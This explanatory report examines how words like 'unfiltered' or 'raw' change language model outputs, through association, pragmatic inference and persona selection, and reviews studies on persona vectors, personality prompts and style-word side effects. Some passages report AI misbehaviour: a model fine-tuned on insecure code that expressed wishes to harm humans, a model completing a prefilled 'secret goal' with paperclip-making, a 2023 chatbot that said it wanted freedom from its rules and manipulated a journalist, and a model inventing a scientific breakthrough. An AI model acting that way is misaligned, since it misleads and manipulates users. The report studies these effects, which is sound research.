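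Unusual wording is a common source of implicatures. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes one type, in which a listener takes an atypical expression as a sign of an atypical situation. "She got the car to stop" suggests that something was wrong with the brakes, because otherwise the speaker would have said "she stopped the car". Similarly, "unfiltered feelings" is longer than "feelings", and a listener may wonder why the speaker added the extra word.

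We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the extra word should change the listener's mind. In an invented example, people describe their feelings in 1,000 messages. The feelings are bad in 300 of them, so the probability of bad feelings before seeing any wording is 0.3. People with bad feelings introduce them as "unfiltered" 40% of the time, and people with good feelings do so 5% of the time.

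Of the 300 unhappy writers, 120 use the word. Of the 700 happy ones, 35 do. That makes 155 messages with "unfiltered", and 120 of them are unhappy:

P(bad | "unfiltered") = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 0.77

The word "unfiltered" raises the probability of bad feelings from 0.3 to 0.77 entirely because unhappy people choose it eight times as often as other people do. No dictionary sense of the word includes unhappiness.

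The probability of bad feelings might be only 0.02 for a beautiful summer's day. Then 20 of the 1,000 writers are unhappy, and 8 of them say "unfiltered", as do 49 of the 980 happy writers. Among the 57 writers who say "unfiltered", the probability of bad feelings is 8 out of 57, or 0.14. That is seven times as high as before, but good feelings are still much more likely. This would explain why the "raw feelings" picture of a summer's day looked great.

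The inference view explains the spatula pictures less well. With these figures, "unfiltered" makes bad feelings more likely than not only if their probability was already above about 0.11, and it is probably lower for spatulas, which few people strongly dislike. The view can still explain the pained pictures if happy people almost never describe their feelings about kitchen tools as unfiltered. If the starting probability is 0.02, unhappy writers would have to use the word more than 49 times as often as happy ones. That isn't absurd, but the explanation then depends on a ratio nobody has measured.

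The people in the example are also describing their own feelings, which they know, so their wording is evidence about those feelings. A user who asks ChatGPT for its unfiltered feelings doesn't know what they are, or whether it has any, so the word can only show what the user suspects or would like to see. One participant in the forum discussion suggested that the request comes across as "you feel bad, show me how bad you feel". On that interpretation, the model depicts misery because the request seems to presuppose it, and the picture is evidence of the user's expectations.

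In formal theories of this reasoning, such as the one in *Conversational Implicatures* (2025), a listener reasons about a speaker who is reasoning about how a listener will take the words. A user might choose "unfiltered", for example, because people know what it hints at. A language model could give the same answer as such a listener without carrying out these steps one by one, if training has made its outputs depend on the wording and the situation in roughly the right proportions.

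### How well models handle implied meaning

The inference view is plausible only if models can interpret implicatures correctly. Recent tests suggest that the strongest models often can, but many others are unreliable.

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models in English and Mandarin Chinese. One of their tasks has 718 items per language, each with a question and an indirect reply, and the model has to decide whether the reply means yes or no. Guessing would get half right. In English, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 85.8%, and the other seven models got between 62.6% and 75.1%.

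A harder task used longer dialogue from television comedies, in which a character breaks a conversational rule to imply something. On the English items, the eight models averaged 52.7% and ten native speakers scored 79%, though Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 86.7%. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with indirect and playful comments from Chinese websites, where eight models averaged 68.7% and people scored 90.8%. The models often recognised that a comment was ironic or playful but misunderstood what the writer was doing with it. A model could misread "unfiltered" in the same way, by responding to a hint of something hidden and then writing something miserable when the user wanted candour.

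In the television dialogue, the models' wrong answers were overly literal more often than people's were. A model that took "unfiltered" too literally would leave material in but otherwise keep its usual tone. If such a model still produces dark outputs, a guess about what the speaker means is probably not the reason. But some of the wrong answers in the tests had only a surface association with the scene, so models can make that kind of mistake too.

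Cao and colleagues warn that their error categories describe the answers, not the mechanism behind them. Correct answers don't show the mechanism either. If someone asks "Are you coming to the party?" and the reply is "I have an exam tomorrow", a model could answer "no" by reasoning about the speaker, or because exams tend to appear near refusals in its training text. The researchers also switched off or minimised built-in reasoning in models that had it. Asking models to reason step by step raised accuracy on the indirect replies by about 4.5 percentage points on average, so the study's results may understate what the models can do when they reason first.

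Tsvilodub and colleagues built programs that follow a theory of implicature step by step and use a language model for some of the steps. The language models were good at suggesting alternatives, such as other things a speaker might have said. They were less good at the formal judgements the theories call for, but better at intuitive ones. So a model may be able to suggest "feelings" and "honest feelings" as alternatives to "unfiltered feelings", but this doesn't show that it compares them when someone simply asks for a picture.

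None of these tests used a loaded word in an instruction. Their results make it possible that current models interpret such words by inferring what the speaker means, and more plausible that the strongest models do.

### Telling association from inference

The two views are hard to separate because the model learns from the same text in both cases. The 40% and 5% in the Bayes example describe how people use "unfiltered", and a model can only have learned such proportions from people's writing. Good writers also take context into account, so a model that predicts their sentences well will tend to leave out the gloom where they would, whether or not what it does counts as inference.

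The cheerful summer picture doesn't decide the question, because association could also explain it. A summer's day has many cheerful associations, which could outweigh those of "raw". The views differ over what effect "unfiltered" should still have when it no longer tells the listener anything about feelings. A few inexpensive experiments could check that, but no one appears to have published any of them for "raw" or "unfiltered".

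One test would be to tell the model that a random generator picked "unfiltered" from a list of six words. The word would then be equally likely whether the feelings are good or bad, so the probability of bad feelings in the Bayes example would stay at 0.3. A listener who understood this would ignore the word. If the model's outputs were still darker than those for "feelings" alone, association would be the better explanation.

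Another experiment would follow Chen and colleagues by using "unfiltered" to describe something other than the answer. A prompt could mention that a neighbour makes unfiltered cider and then ask for the model's feelings about spatulas, while a control prompt mentions cloudy cider instead. Mentioning unfiltered cider doesn't imply that the user expects hidden resentment, so darker answers to that prompt than to the control would suggest that the word itself affects the model's answers.

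The opposite test would keep the implication and drop the word, for example with "How do you feel about spatulas? You don't have to be polite." If that makes the output as dark as "unfiltered feelings" does, the word "unfiltered" can't be the whole cause. It wouldn't prove that the model infers what the speaker means, though, because "you don't have to be polite" has its own associations with past text.

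The results would probably be mixed. The examples of the cold feet that became a hurt ankle and Henry's koalas suggest that associations persist even where they make little sense. The size of this effect for an emotional adjective in a large current model is unknown, and it could be small compared with the effect of an ordinary, sensible inference.

### Retraining on balanced text

In the discussion of the ChatGPT pictures, one participant proposed a more drastic experiment. Someone would train a language model in the usual way, then use it to find every passage in the training text that mentions unfiltered feelings and label each as good or bad. They would discard passages until the two kinds were equally common, train a new model from scratch on the balanced text, and ask it for its unfiltered feelings. The participant expected the gloom to disappear, which would mean that nothing deep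 was going on, but thought it would be very interesting to be wrong.

Balancing the training text would be a strong test of whether the gloom comes from that text. If the gloom disappeared, the idea that loaded words reveal a real state would lose much of its support, at least for this phrase. The test would be much less useful for choosing between association and inference, because both predict a change in the same direction. Balancing the text weakens the association, and it also changes the proportions from which a listener would infer what the speaker means.

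An equal mix might not remove the effect. In the Bayes example, 845 of the 1,000 messages don't contain "unfiltered", and 180 of those, about 21%, describe bad feelings. If half of the messages with "unfiltered" described bad feelings, the rate would still be more than twice as high as in the messages without it. To make the word uninformative, the experimenter would have to lower the rate in the "unfiltered" messages to about 21% too.

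If the model's output were still gloomy after the retraining, there would be several possible reasons. The model might have learned the gloom from phrases such as "brutally honest" or "how I really feel", which the experimenter had left unchanged. It might have generalised from what people say about filters keeping unpleasant things out, which would be closer to inference. Or the gloom might come from something other than the text. To narrow these down, the experimenter would have to balance a whole family of related expressions.

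Nobody seems to have run the experiment, probably mainly because of the cost. It requires training a model twice and having the complete training text, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT. Both models would also need the same post-training, or differences in post-training could explain any difference between them. A small model would be cheaper, but its results might not apply to a large one, since Smilga's smallest model often ignored the first half of a two-sentence prompt. Further training an existing open model on cheerful passages about unfiltered feelings would cost even less, but it would overwrite the old association instead of showing what happens without it.

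A sensible first step would be to search public collections of web text for "unfiltered feelings" and "raw feelings", rate the passages by hand, and count how many are negative. C4 and FineWeb would be suitable, since Köprü and colleagues took some of their prompts from a filtered version of them. The count would show whether the phrases tend to appear in negative text.

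## The view that the word selects a character

On the character view, a loaded word makes some speakers more likely than others, and the model then continues as one of those speakers would, with habits that aren't part of the word's meaning. A furious blogger, the narrator of a memoir and a robot in a science-fiction story could all promise "unfiltered feelings", and they would go on in very different ways. Counting the passages around the phrase would show what people tend to write after it without identifying what kind of person writes it.

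For the nurse, "raw" might shift the output from a helpful assistant's voice towards that of someone writing a harrowing hospital memoir. The narrator might swear, distrust managers and remember every patient who died. The nurse asked for none of these details, but they would all suit the narrator. Association can explain each detail separately, whereas the character view predicts that they will tend to appear together.

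### How a helpful assistant becomes the default

Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author, who has to understand characters to write them. In one example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it too. He gives her a lukewarm reference. Predicting a story like this requires some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. By the end of pretraining, a model can simulate many characters, or *personas*, based on real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users normally interact with.

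According to Marks and colleagues, training a model on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. They cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary coding requests. The models then expressed a wish to harm humans, which has no obvious connection with code. Models didn't show this broader change when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was the same in both cases, but someone who secretly adds security flaws is probably malicious, while someone who adds them on request is following instructions.

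The other characters remain available after post-training. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and others that found a scale in models' internal activity with the Assistant at one end, near helpful professionals. Emotional conversations could move a model away from that end, and it then behaved less like an assistant. A request for "raw feelings" might start a similar shift, though the finding concerns whole conversations rather than single adjectives.

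### A self behind the polite one

The word "unfiltered" hints that something has been withheld. When a user says it to an assistant trained to be polite, it could evoke a familiar character from novels and films, the servant or robot whose good manners hide years of resentment. The model would then write what that character says when it finally speaks freely.

Marks and colleagues raise the related worry that a model trained to say it has no emotions might treat the Assistant as a character who has emotions and is hiding them, perhaps under pressure. If so, post-training could create the suppressed character that a request for an "unfiltered" answer later brings out.

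Marks and colleagues also show that a model can fill in a secret it has been told exists. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, with a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal for dangerous AIs in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal. A request for hidden feelings could likewise lead a model to fill them in.

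The best-known case of a chatbot with a hidden self is from February 2023, when Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, spent about two hours talking to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's idea of the parts of ourselves that we repress. The chatbot wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free and alive. Later it told Roose that it loved him and tried to convince him that he was unhappily married. Microsoft soon limited the length of chats, explaining that very long ones could confuse the model.

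The conversation fits the character view well, but it is poor evidence about what an adjective can do by itself. Roose's question had introduced the idea of a dark, repressed side, so the model didn't have to get it from a loaded word. The model's own dramatic replies over two hours could also have moved it far from its usual manner.

### How to find a persona inside a model

Readers may see a character in a model's output even if nothing inside the model corresponds to one. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, a way to look for character traits in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and builds on it.

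To find the vector for rudeness, for example, researchers write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model to be rude, and the other tells it not to be. The model answers the same 20 questions under all ten prompts, which gives 100 rude answers and 100 polite ones. The researchers pick one layer of the model, which is one of its successive stages of processing, and average the activations over all the tokens in each answer. They then average over each group of answers and subtract:

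v = (average activation for rude answers) − (average activation for polite answers)

Both groups answer the same questions, so most of what the questions contribute cancels out. What remains is a direction from polite towards rude.

Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the activations for rude answers average (5, 2) and those for polite answers average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the two averages. A new answer with the activation (3, 9) is halfway from polite to rude on this measure, and its unusual second number doesn't affect this.

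Researchers can also add the vector while the model is writing:

new activation = old activation + α × v

The number α scales the vector, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. If adding the vector makes the answers ruder, the direction can influence rudeness rather than merely correlating with it.

Izawa and colleagues tried this with six personas, including "evil", "humorous" and a chronically helpless "loser", on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In each model, three *attention heads*, components that carry information from one token to another, contributed strongly to all the personas. Adding the vectors at those three heads alone was enough to bring out the traits. The heads mainly affected style, with little effect on facts or on how well the model followed instructions.

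The result gives the character view some support, because it suggests that models use some of the same mechanisms to produce very different personas. But if those mechanisms mostly change style, a "persona" in these experiments may be more like a tone of voice than a person with beliefs and motives.

A persona vector also contains everything that differed between the two sets of instructions, whatever its name suggests. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, use seven targets from the persona vectors work, including "impolite". They note that such labels indicate the two sides of an experiment and don't mean that the behaviour is good or bad. A label can also be too narrow. If a researcher got rude answers by asking for blunt ones, the "impolite" vector would partly measure frankness, and a frank but courteous answer would score as somewhat rude. This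 is a serious problem for studying "unfiltered", because a user who writes it may want a frank but courteous answer.

### What personality adjectives do to test scores

If adjectives select characters, they should affect behaviour they don't describe. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on this. It uses the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions).

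The system prompt for each trait consisted of adjectives from a list of 104 opposing pairs. The prompt for low conscientiousness told the model to respond like someone who is "extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and six similar things. Five models then answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and commonsense morality (one part of ETHICS).

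Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without a personality prompt and then with one.

| Model | MMLU, low conscientiousness | TruthfulQA, low conscientiousness | Commonsense morality, low conscientiousness | TruthfulQA, high extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.6 / 67.8 | 83.2 / 44.4 | 71.4 / 38.7 | 83.2 / 78.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.8 / 69.8 | 71.5 / 43.3 | 67.0 / 45.2 | 71.5 / 62.1 |
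| Llama 3 8B | 63.5 / 58.9 | 49.6 / 50.6 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 49.6 / 46.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.0 / 86.3 | 77.2 / 65.0 | 64.9 / 60.1 | 77.2 / 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.4 / 88.3 | 78.1 / 72.9 | 71.5 / 67.0 | 78.1 / 73.7 |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, and GPT-4.1 changed the most. In another test, which challenged the model's answers, GPT-4.1 normally changed its answer 9.5% of the time, but it did so 98.8% of the time with the low-conscientiousness prompt. Fitz and colleagues write that this prompt lowered scores on safety tasks by 20 to 40 points for all three of the models they focus on, but their figures for Llama 4 Maverick show no loss larger than about 12 points.

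A model told to be careless and negligent gets more answers wrong, as one might expect. But all five models also did worse on TruthfulQA when given the extraversion prompt, which asked for traits such as friendly, talkative, bold and cheerful and didn't mention honesty or accuracy. GPT-4.1's general knowledge score fell by only 0.1 points with the same prompt. Fitz and colleagues connect the lower TruthfulQA scores with research on people, in which extraversion goes with a greater willingness to deceive. A simpler possibility is that a bold, chatty speaker is more likely to repeat a popular misconception. In both explanations, the adjectives change the answers by changing the sort of speaker the model imitates.

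The models also filled in a personality questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. With the low-conscientiousness prompt, GPT-4.1's score for neuroticism rose from 2.47 to 3.85, and its score for agreeableness fell from 4.13 to 2.85. "Unsure" might explain a little of the rise in neuroticism, but none of the ten adjectives describes an unkind speaker. The prompt seems to have changed traits it didn't name along with those it did, as the character view predicts.

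The low-agreeableness prompt cut GPT-4.1's commonsense morality score from 71.4% to 41.3% and barely affected MMLU. The prompt's adjectives included "extremely immoral" and "extremely dishonest", so the model was following instructions when it gave worse moral answers. This makes the result less informative than it looks.

All of these prompts are also far stronger than a single "raw". They contain around ten adjectives for one trait, each preceded by "extremely". They describe the speaker, whereas the nurse's adjective describes the account she wants. The study shows that personality adjectives can have wide effects, but it is unknown how much of this happens with one loaded word in an ordinary request.

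### Is a character more than a bundle of associations?

A sceptic could reply that "character" is only a convenient name for associations that occur together. Writers often describe careless people as anxious and difficult too, so a model that has learned these links could produce all three traits without simulating anybody. The Big Five came from studies of the adjectives people use to describe each other. Persona vectors also seem to have parts. Marks and colleagues report that the vector for "evil" breaks down into features, including ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

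*Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) makes this objection harder to dismiss. Xu and Sheng ran 10,000 harmless instructions with and without a system prompt asking for a style, then subtracted one set's average activations from the other's, much as for a persona vector. This gave usable directions for happy, sad and poetic answers, and for answers in French and Chinese. A language is not a character, so finding a direction for a trait doesn't show that the trait belongs to a character.

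Xu and Sheng also added the directions for "pessimistic" and "poetic" together, and GPT-4 judged that 95% of the resulting answers had the mixed style. That looks more like mixing traits than selecting one character, although a pessimistic poet could also be a single character.

Defenders of the character view can point to the insecure code results. Texts about faulty code don't usually discuss harming humanity, so a direct association between the two should be weak. The idea of a malicious person who might do both connects them much more easily. The same code also had different effects depending on whether someone had asked for it, which is hard to explain by associations with the code alone. An association theorist could still say that the requests brought in different associations, but would then have to consider who is doing what and why, which is most of what people mean by a character.

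That evidence comes from training, which changes the model permanently in a way that a word in a prompt doesn't. Marks and colleagues link the two because the same persona vectors are involved whether a prompt or training changes a model's personality. They are less sure that the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does. Some features, for example, appear only after post-training, and a few of these concern questions about the model's emotions. A request for "raw feelings" could involve such features, and the answer then wouldn't come entirely from characters the model learned in pretraining.

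The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same facts. If "raw" reliably produces swearing, distrust and gloom together, then "character" is a useful summary, even if the mechanism is a set of linked associations. The character view adds something only if it predicts changes that associations with the word would not.

### Measuring the shift before the model answers

Someone could test this by checking whether "raw" or "unfiltered" shifts the model's activations along a known persona direction before the model has written anything. A gloomy opening line can affect the rest of an account, so a measurement taken halfway through wouldn't show whether the shift came from that line or from the adjective.

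No one seems to have published such a measurement for "raw" or "unfiltered". It would require a model whose activations the experimenter can inspect, which outsiders can't do with ChatGPT. The experimenter would first extract directions for the default Assistant and for traits such as rudeness, sadness and distrust. Standard persona vectors average over finished answers, so it would be safer to extract new ones from the last token of the prompt. Xu and Sheng already take their activations from the final token position.

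The next step would be to write many pairs of prompts like the nurse's, with and without the loaded word, and measure how far the word moves the activations along each direction. Some pairs should use a plain adjective such as "detailed" instead, to show how much adding any word moves them. Others should use "raw" where it has nothing to do with feelings, as in a recipe with raw milk.

The case that "raw" selects a character would be stronger if the word moved the activations towards rudeness, sadness and distrust together, in roughly the proportions that appear when a prompt explicitly asks for a character with long-suppressed resentment. It would be stronger still if some of these traits rarely appear near "raw" in ordinary text. Association would explain a shift towards sadness alone at least as well as a character would, since the activations at the end of a prompt still carry traces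 of the words in it.

If activations didn't shift along any of the measured directions, that would be evidence against the character view, but it wouldn't refute it. Razdan and Balamurugan trained simple classifiers to tell whether activations came from answers with a given trait or from answers with its opposite. On questions not used in training, the classifiers were right 89.3% of the time on average. After an edit that removed a single direction for the trait, newly trained classifiers were still right 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Information about a trait can therefore survive outside the one direction that researchers have measured.

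A final experiment would subtract the shift that "raw" causes and then let the model write. If the swearing, distrust and gloom all faded while the account stayed candid, the shift probably links them. As a control, the experimenter would need to make an equally large change in a random direction, because even small changes can alter a text. When Razdan and Balamurugan removed one component of their own intervention, 285 of 480 answers changed, with no consistent change in the traits they were trying to suppress.

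## How often a style word changes more than was asked

Researchers can see what a word does to a model by comparing outputs written with and without it, even if they don't know whether the word works through association, inference or a character. Two studies have done this on a large scale for words such as "enthusiastic", "witty" and "concise", but not for "raw" or "unfiltered". Both found that models often change things the word doesn't mention.

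### A thesaurus of what words do

Jones and colleagues looked for pairs of words that a model treats as near-synonyms but people don't. If asking a model for playful text has almost the same effect as asking it for insulting text, someone who asks for playful text probably won't get what they expect. Their two tasks, writing and editing, gave 27,084 possible pairs, far too many to check by reading outputs, so their method, TED (*thesaurus error detector*), starts with a shortlist.

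TED turns each word into a vector that records what the word does to the model. The model answers an ethical question, such as why it is okay for a company to test its products on animals, and then edits the answer to be as enthusiastic as possible. The researchers go back to the plain instruction, which only tells the model to edit the response, and calculate how its first word would have to change to produce the enthusiastic version. Inside the model, that word is a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The vector for "enthusiastic" is

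v(enthusiastic) = average of ∇ₑ log P(enthusiastic edit | plain instruction)

where e is the embedding, P is the probability that the model gives to the edit, and the average covers 100 prompts. The symbol ∇ₑ stands for the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to e would raise log P fastest. Nobody has to define "enthusiastic" for this, because the vector comes entirely from what the model writes when the word is there.

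TED then compares the vectors by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In two dimensions, for example, (3, 4) has a similarity of 1 with (6, 8) and 0 with (4, −3). For Llama 3 8B Instruct, two words counted as similar if they scored at least 0.98 (an angle of less than 12 degrees) and as dissimilar if they scored below −0.5. The thresholds for Mistral 7B Instruct were 0.93 and −0.1.

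Ten crowd workers then labelled 1,260 pairs that had come out as very similar or very dissimilar. In a typical question, they imagined telling someone to make a text clearer and getting back one that was more existential, then said whether that change would be expected, unexpected or neither. Three workers answered each question, and a pair counted only if all three agreed.

Jones and colleagues use the term *unexpected side effect* for cases where the model treats two words alike but people don't expect the two qualities to go together. In their example, a user asks for light-hearted text and the model writes something insulting. An *inadequate update* is the reverse, where people expect one quality to come with another but the model treats the two as dissimilar. Someone might ask for a thorough report and get one that is no more detailed.

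Finally, Jones and colleagues checked the shortlisted pairs against real outputs. For the writing task, the model responded to 100 requests for texts such as blog posts, letters and memos, once with the style word and once without it. GPT-4 then read both texts in random order and picked the one that showed more of the suspected side effect, such as being insulting, or picked neither. The *success rate* is the percentage of comparisons in which the suspected change appeared.

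The table shows the average success rates for unexpected side effects, based on human labels. The baseline is a set of pairs that people had labeled unexpected, chosen without considering how similar the model's vectors were.

| Model and task | TED's pairs | Baseline pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, writing | 79.7% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, editing | 85.6% | 43.2% |
| Mistral 7B, writing | 66.5% | 36.6% |
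| Mistral 7B, editing | 71.0% | 44.0% |

The 48.1% baseline is roughly what chance would produce. If a word had no effect on a trait and GPT-4 always chose one of the two texts, it would pick the style word's text about half the time. TED's pairs are well above this baseline. For Llama 3 8B's writing, 56.7% of TED's pairs had a success rate of at least 90%, compared with 10% of the baseline pairs. The vectors came from edits to answers about ethics, so they also predicted behaviour on a different kind of task.

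Inadequate updates were rarer and weaker. In Llama 3 8B's writing, TED found only three using the human labels, with an average success rate of 28.0%, against 12.2% for the baseline. These models seem to have added unrequested qualities more often than they left out expected ones, although Jones and colleagues note that TED may be worse at finding omissions.

TED searches for the worst pairs, so these success rates measure how well the search works, not the share of style words that have side effects.

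The editing task also matters because it imitates a step in Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model edits its own answers to follow written principles and then learns from the edits. When Mistral 7B edited answers to promote the "value of freedom", GPT-4 judged 85% of them more manipulative than answers edited without that phrase. A side effect at this stage could become part of the model's ordinary behaviour, so users would see it even if they hadn't typed a loaded word.

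### The enthusiastic telescope article

The best-known pair from the study is "enthusiastic" and "dishonest". When Llama 3 8B wrote enthusiastic texts, GPT-4 judged them more dishonest than the plain ones in 97 of 100 comparisons, less dishonest in two, and chose neither in one. Each comparison shows only which text was more dishonest, so this doesn't mean that 97% of the enthusiastic texts were dishonest.

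One request was for an article about the James Webb Space Telescope's latest findings. The plain article already has a rather excited tone, with "groundbreaking discoveries" in the headline, but it describes real images, among the telescope's first, of the Carina Nebula and the Southern Ring Nebula. The enthusiastic article has a headline in capitals and tells readers to get ready to have their minds blown. It then says the telescope has finally answered the question of water on Mars by detecting water vapour in the atmosphere, and calls this a major breakthrough and a possible sign of life.

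Astronomers have known since the 1960s that the Martian atmosphere contains a little water vapour, so this is not a breakthrough. A plausible explanation is that an enthusiastic article about "latest findings" needs exciting findings, and a small model that has learned few of them exaggerates or invents one. The test prompts also strongly encouraged exaggeration by asking for an enthusiastic article and then telling the model to make sure it was "maximally" enthusiastic, which few users would write.

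For Mistral 7B, "witty" texts were more disrespectful than plain ones in 98 of 100 comparisons. GPT-4 found no difference in the other two.

These two results come from a version of the experiment in which GPT-4, instead of crowd workers, decided which changes people would find unexpected. GPT-4 also wrote the requests and judged the outputs. The human-labelled pairs are safer to rely on, and some are just as striking. For example, Llama 3 8B's enthusiastic texts were more obnoxious 99% of the time.

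In the human-labelled list for Llama 3 8B's writing, 22 of the 30 pairs start from "humorous", "quirky", "playful" or "witty", so the 79.7% average largely reflects what happens when a small model is asked to be funny. The other eight pairs start from "imaginative", "enthusiastic", "sentimental" or "brotherly" and average about 69%. They range from 99% for "imaginative" and "obnoxious" to 6% for "brotherly" and "hateful".

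Some of GPT-4's individual judgements are also hard to accept, and would be little help to someone worried about offending readers. It judged Mistral 7B's humorous essay on traditional farming, which was about the "Hilarious Comeback of Grandpa's Farming Techniques", more hateful than the plain essay. It also judged Llama 3 8B's quirky article on data privacy, which opened with a toaster that watches its owner, more harmful than the plain article.

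Jones and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on 200 pairs of outputs from two of the side effects. GPT-4 matched the majority of three annotators 84% of the time. Individual annotators matched it 91% of the time, a figure raised by counting each annotator's own vote in the majority. When all three annotators agreed, GPT-4 matched them 97% of the time. The annotators also found the side effects more often than GPT-4 did. So those two side effects weren't just artifacts of using GPT-4 as the judge, but the check covers only a small part of the list. GPT-4 and people could agree on whether a chirpy article is unpleasant and still disagree on whether a farming joke is hateful.

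### What "concise" costs

*A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested common style words against each other instead of searching for bad pairs. The researchers collected the words from 127 papers on conversational agents and merged those with similar meanings, which left 12: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious, polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient. Of the 342 agents described in the papers, 52% had only one style word in their instructions.

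The experiment used 200 opening messages, half requests for help and half small talk. Each test prompt named the topic and ended with a sentence such as "Please be concise in your response." For every message, a model wrote five replies for each style word and one neutral reply, or 61 replies per message and 12,200 in total. The models were Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-8B then judged each styled reply against the neutral one on all 12 qualities.

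Averaged over the three models, concise replies won 25.6% of the comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness, where 50% would mean no difference. Asking for "efficient" replies also made them shorter but lowered expertise and helpfulness less. Cho and colleagues point out that an expert's reply can be concise. For example, a doctor who says "Stop taking it tonight, and call me if the rash spreads" sounds more expert than one who needs three paragraphs to give the same advice.

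The effects weren't always the same in both directions. Asking for an expert reply made the reply seem more efficient (a 66.0% win rate), but asking for an efficient reply made it seem less expert. Impartial replies seemed less empathetic (40.1%), while empathetic replies seemed slightly more impartial (57.6%). A method like TED would miss this difference, because the cosine similarity of two words is the same in either direction.

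Cho and colleagues then tried to fix five side effects by also asking for the lost quality, for example by requesting a reply that was both concise and expert. The table shows the win rates against neutral replies for prompts with only the original word and for prompts with both words.

| Model | Original word, added word | Win rate on the original quality | Win rate on the added quality |
|---|---|---|---|
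| Llama 3 8B | concise, expert | 0.81 → 0.48 | 0.28 → 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | efficient, helpful | 0.53 → 0.39 | 0.29 → 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | curious, empathetic | 0.82 → 0.93 | 0.44 → 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | engaging, impartial | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | polite, efficient | 0.70 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.64 |

Adding "expert" brought expertise back, but the replies were no longer more concise than neutral ones. Replies to a prompt with "expert" alone scored 0.48 on concision and 0.71 on expertise, almost exactly the same as replies to the prompt with both words. Judging by these scores, "concise" no longer had any effect. The combination with "helpful" also made Llama 3 8B's replies somewhat less efficient. In the other three cases, adding the second word did not reduce the quality named by the first, and "polite" and "efficient" seemed to strengthen each other's effects.

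Reversing the two words didn't remove the side effects. Cho and colleagues also tried leaving the prompt unchanged and adding a vector for the lost quality to the model's activations, much as researchers do with persona vectors. For "concise" and "expert", this worked less well than adding the extra word. Expertise rose to 0.66, and concision fell to 0.37.

These scores depend heavily on the judge, Qwen3-8B, which had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for a tie, even when the question made little sense. For example, it had to decide which of two replies to the opening message "Excuse me. Is this seat taken?" was more expert. In such cases, a judge may well pick the longer reply. Cho and colleagues found that length correlated with several of the scores, and that side effects were generally stronger in small talk than in requests for help. They report no comparison with human raters.

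A simple control would be to ask for replies of under 40 words without using the word "concise". If those replies lost just as badly on expertise, the cause would be their length, or how the judge scores length, rather than the word itself.

### Larger models and measurements without a judge

The side effects might largely disappear in better models. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were small when they came out and are now old. With GPT-5-mini, the most recent model in either study, style words in requests for help had only weak effects on other qualities.

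Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, to rewrite texts with requests such as "make this slightly more formal". They then measured the results' reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas instead of a judge.

Chang and colleagues treat each text as a point in a space with these four dimensions. A request describes a movement from the original text to a target, and the rewrite makes a movement of its own. The part of that movement at right angles to the requested one is the side effect. Their measure, *orthogonality*, is

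orthogonality = (size of the sideways movement) / (size of the whole movement)

and it runs from 0 for a rewrite that stays on course to 1 for one that only drifts sideways. Suppose someone asks for a text that is 0.3 units harder to read. The model makes it 0.3 units harder and, without being asked, 0.3 units more formal. The whole movement is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so the orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42 ≈ 0.71.

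The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.718, which means that the unrequested change in a typical rewrite was about as large as the requested one. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. The median error in the requested direction fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. But unrequested changes persisted in both larger and newer models.

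Generating many rewrites and keeping the best reduced the side effects, so the models could produce better texts than they usually did. However, this method takes a lot of computation. In a simpler test that covered only difficulty and formality, extra training of Llama 3.1 8B worked about as well as choosing the best of 128 attempts, but some side effects remained.

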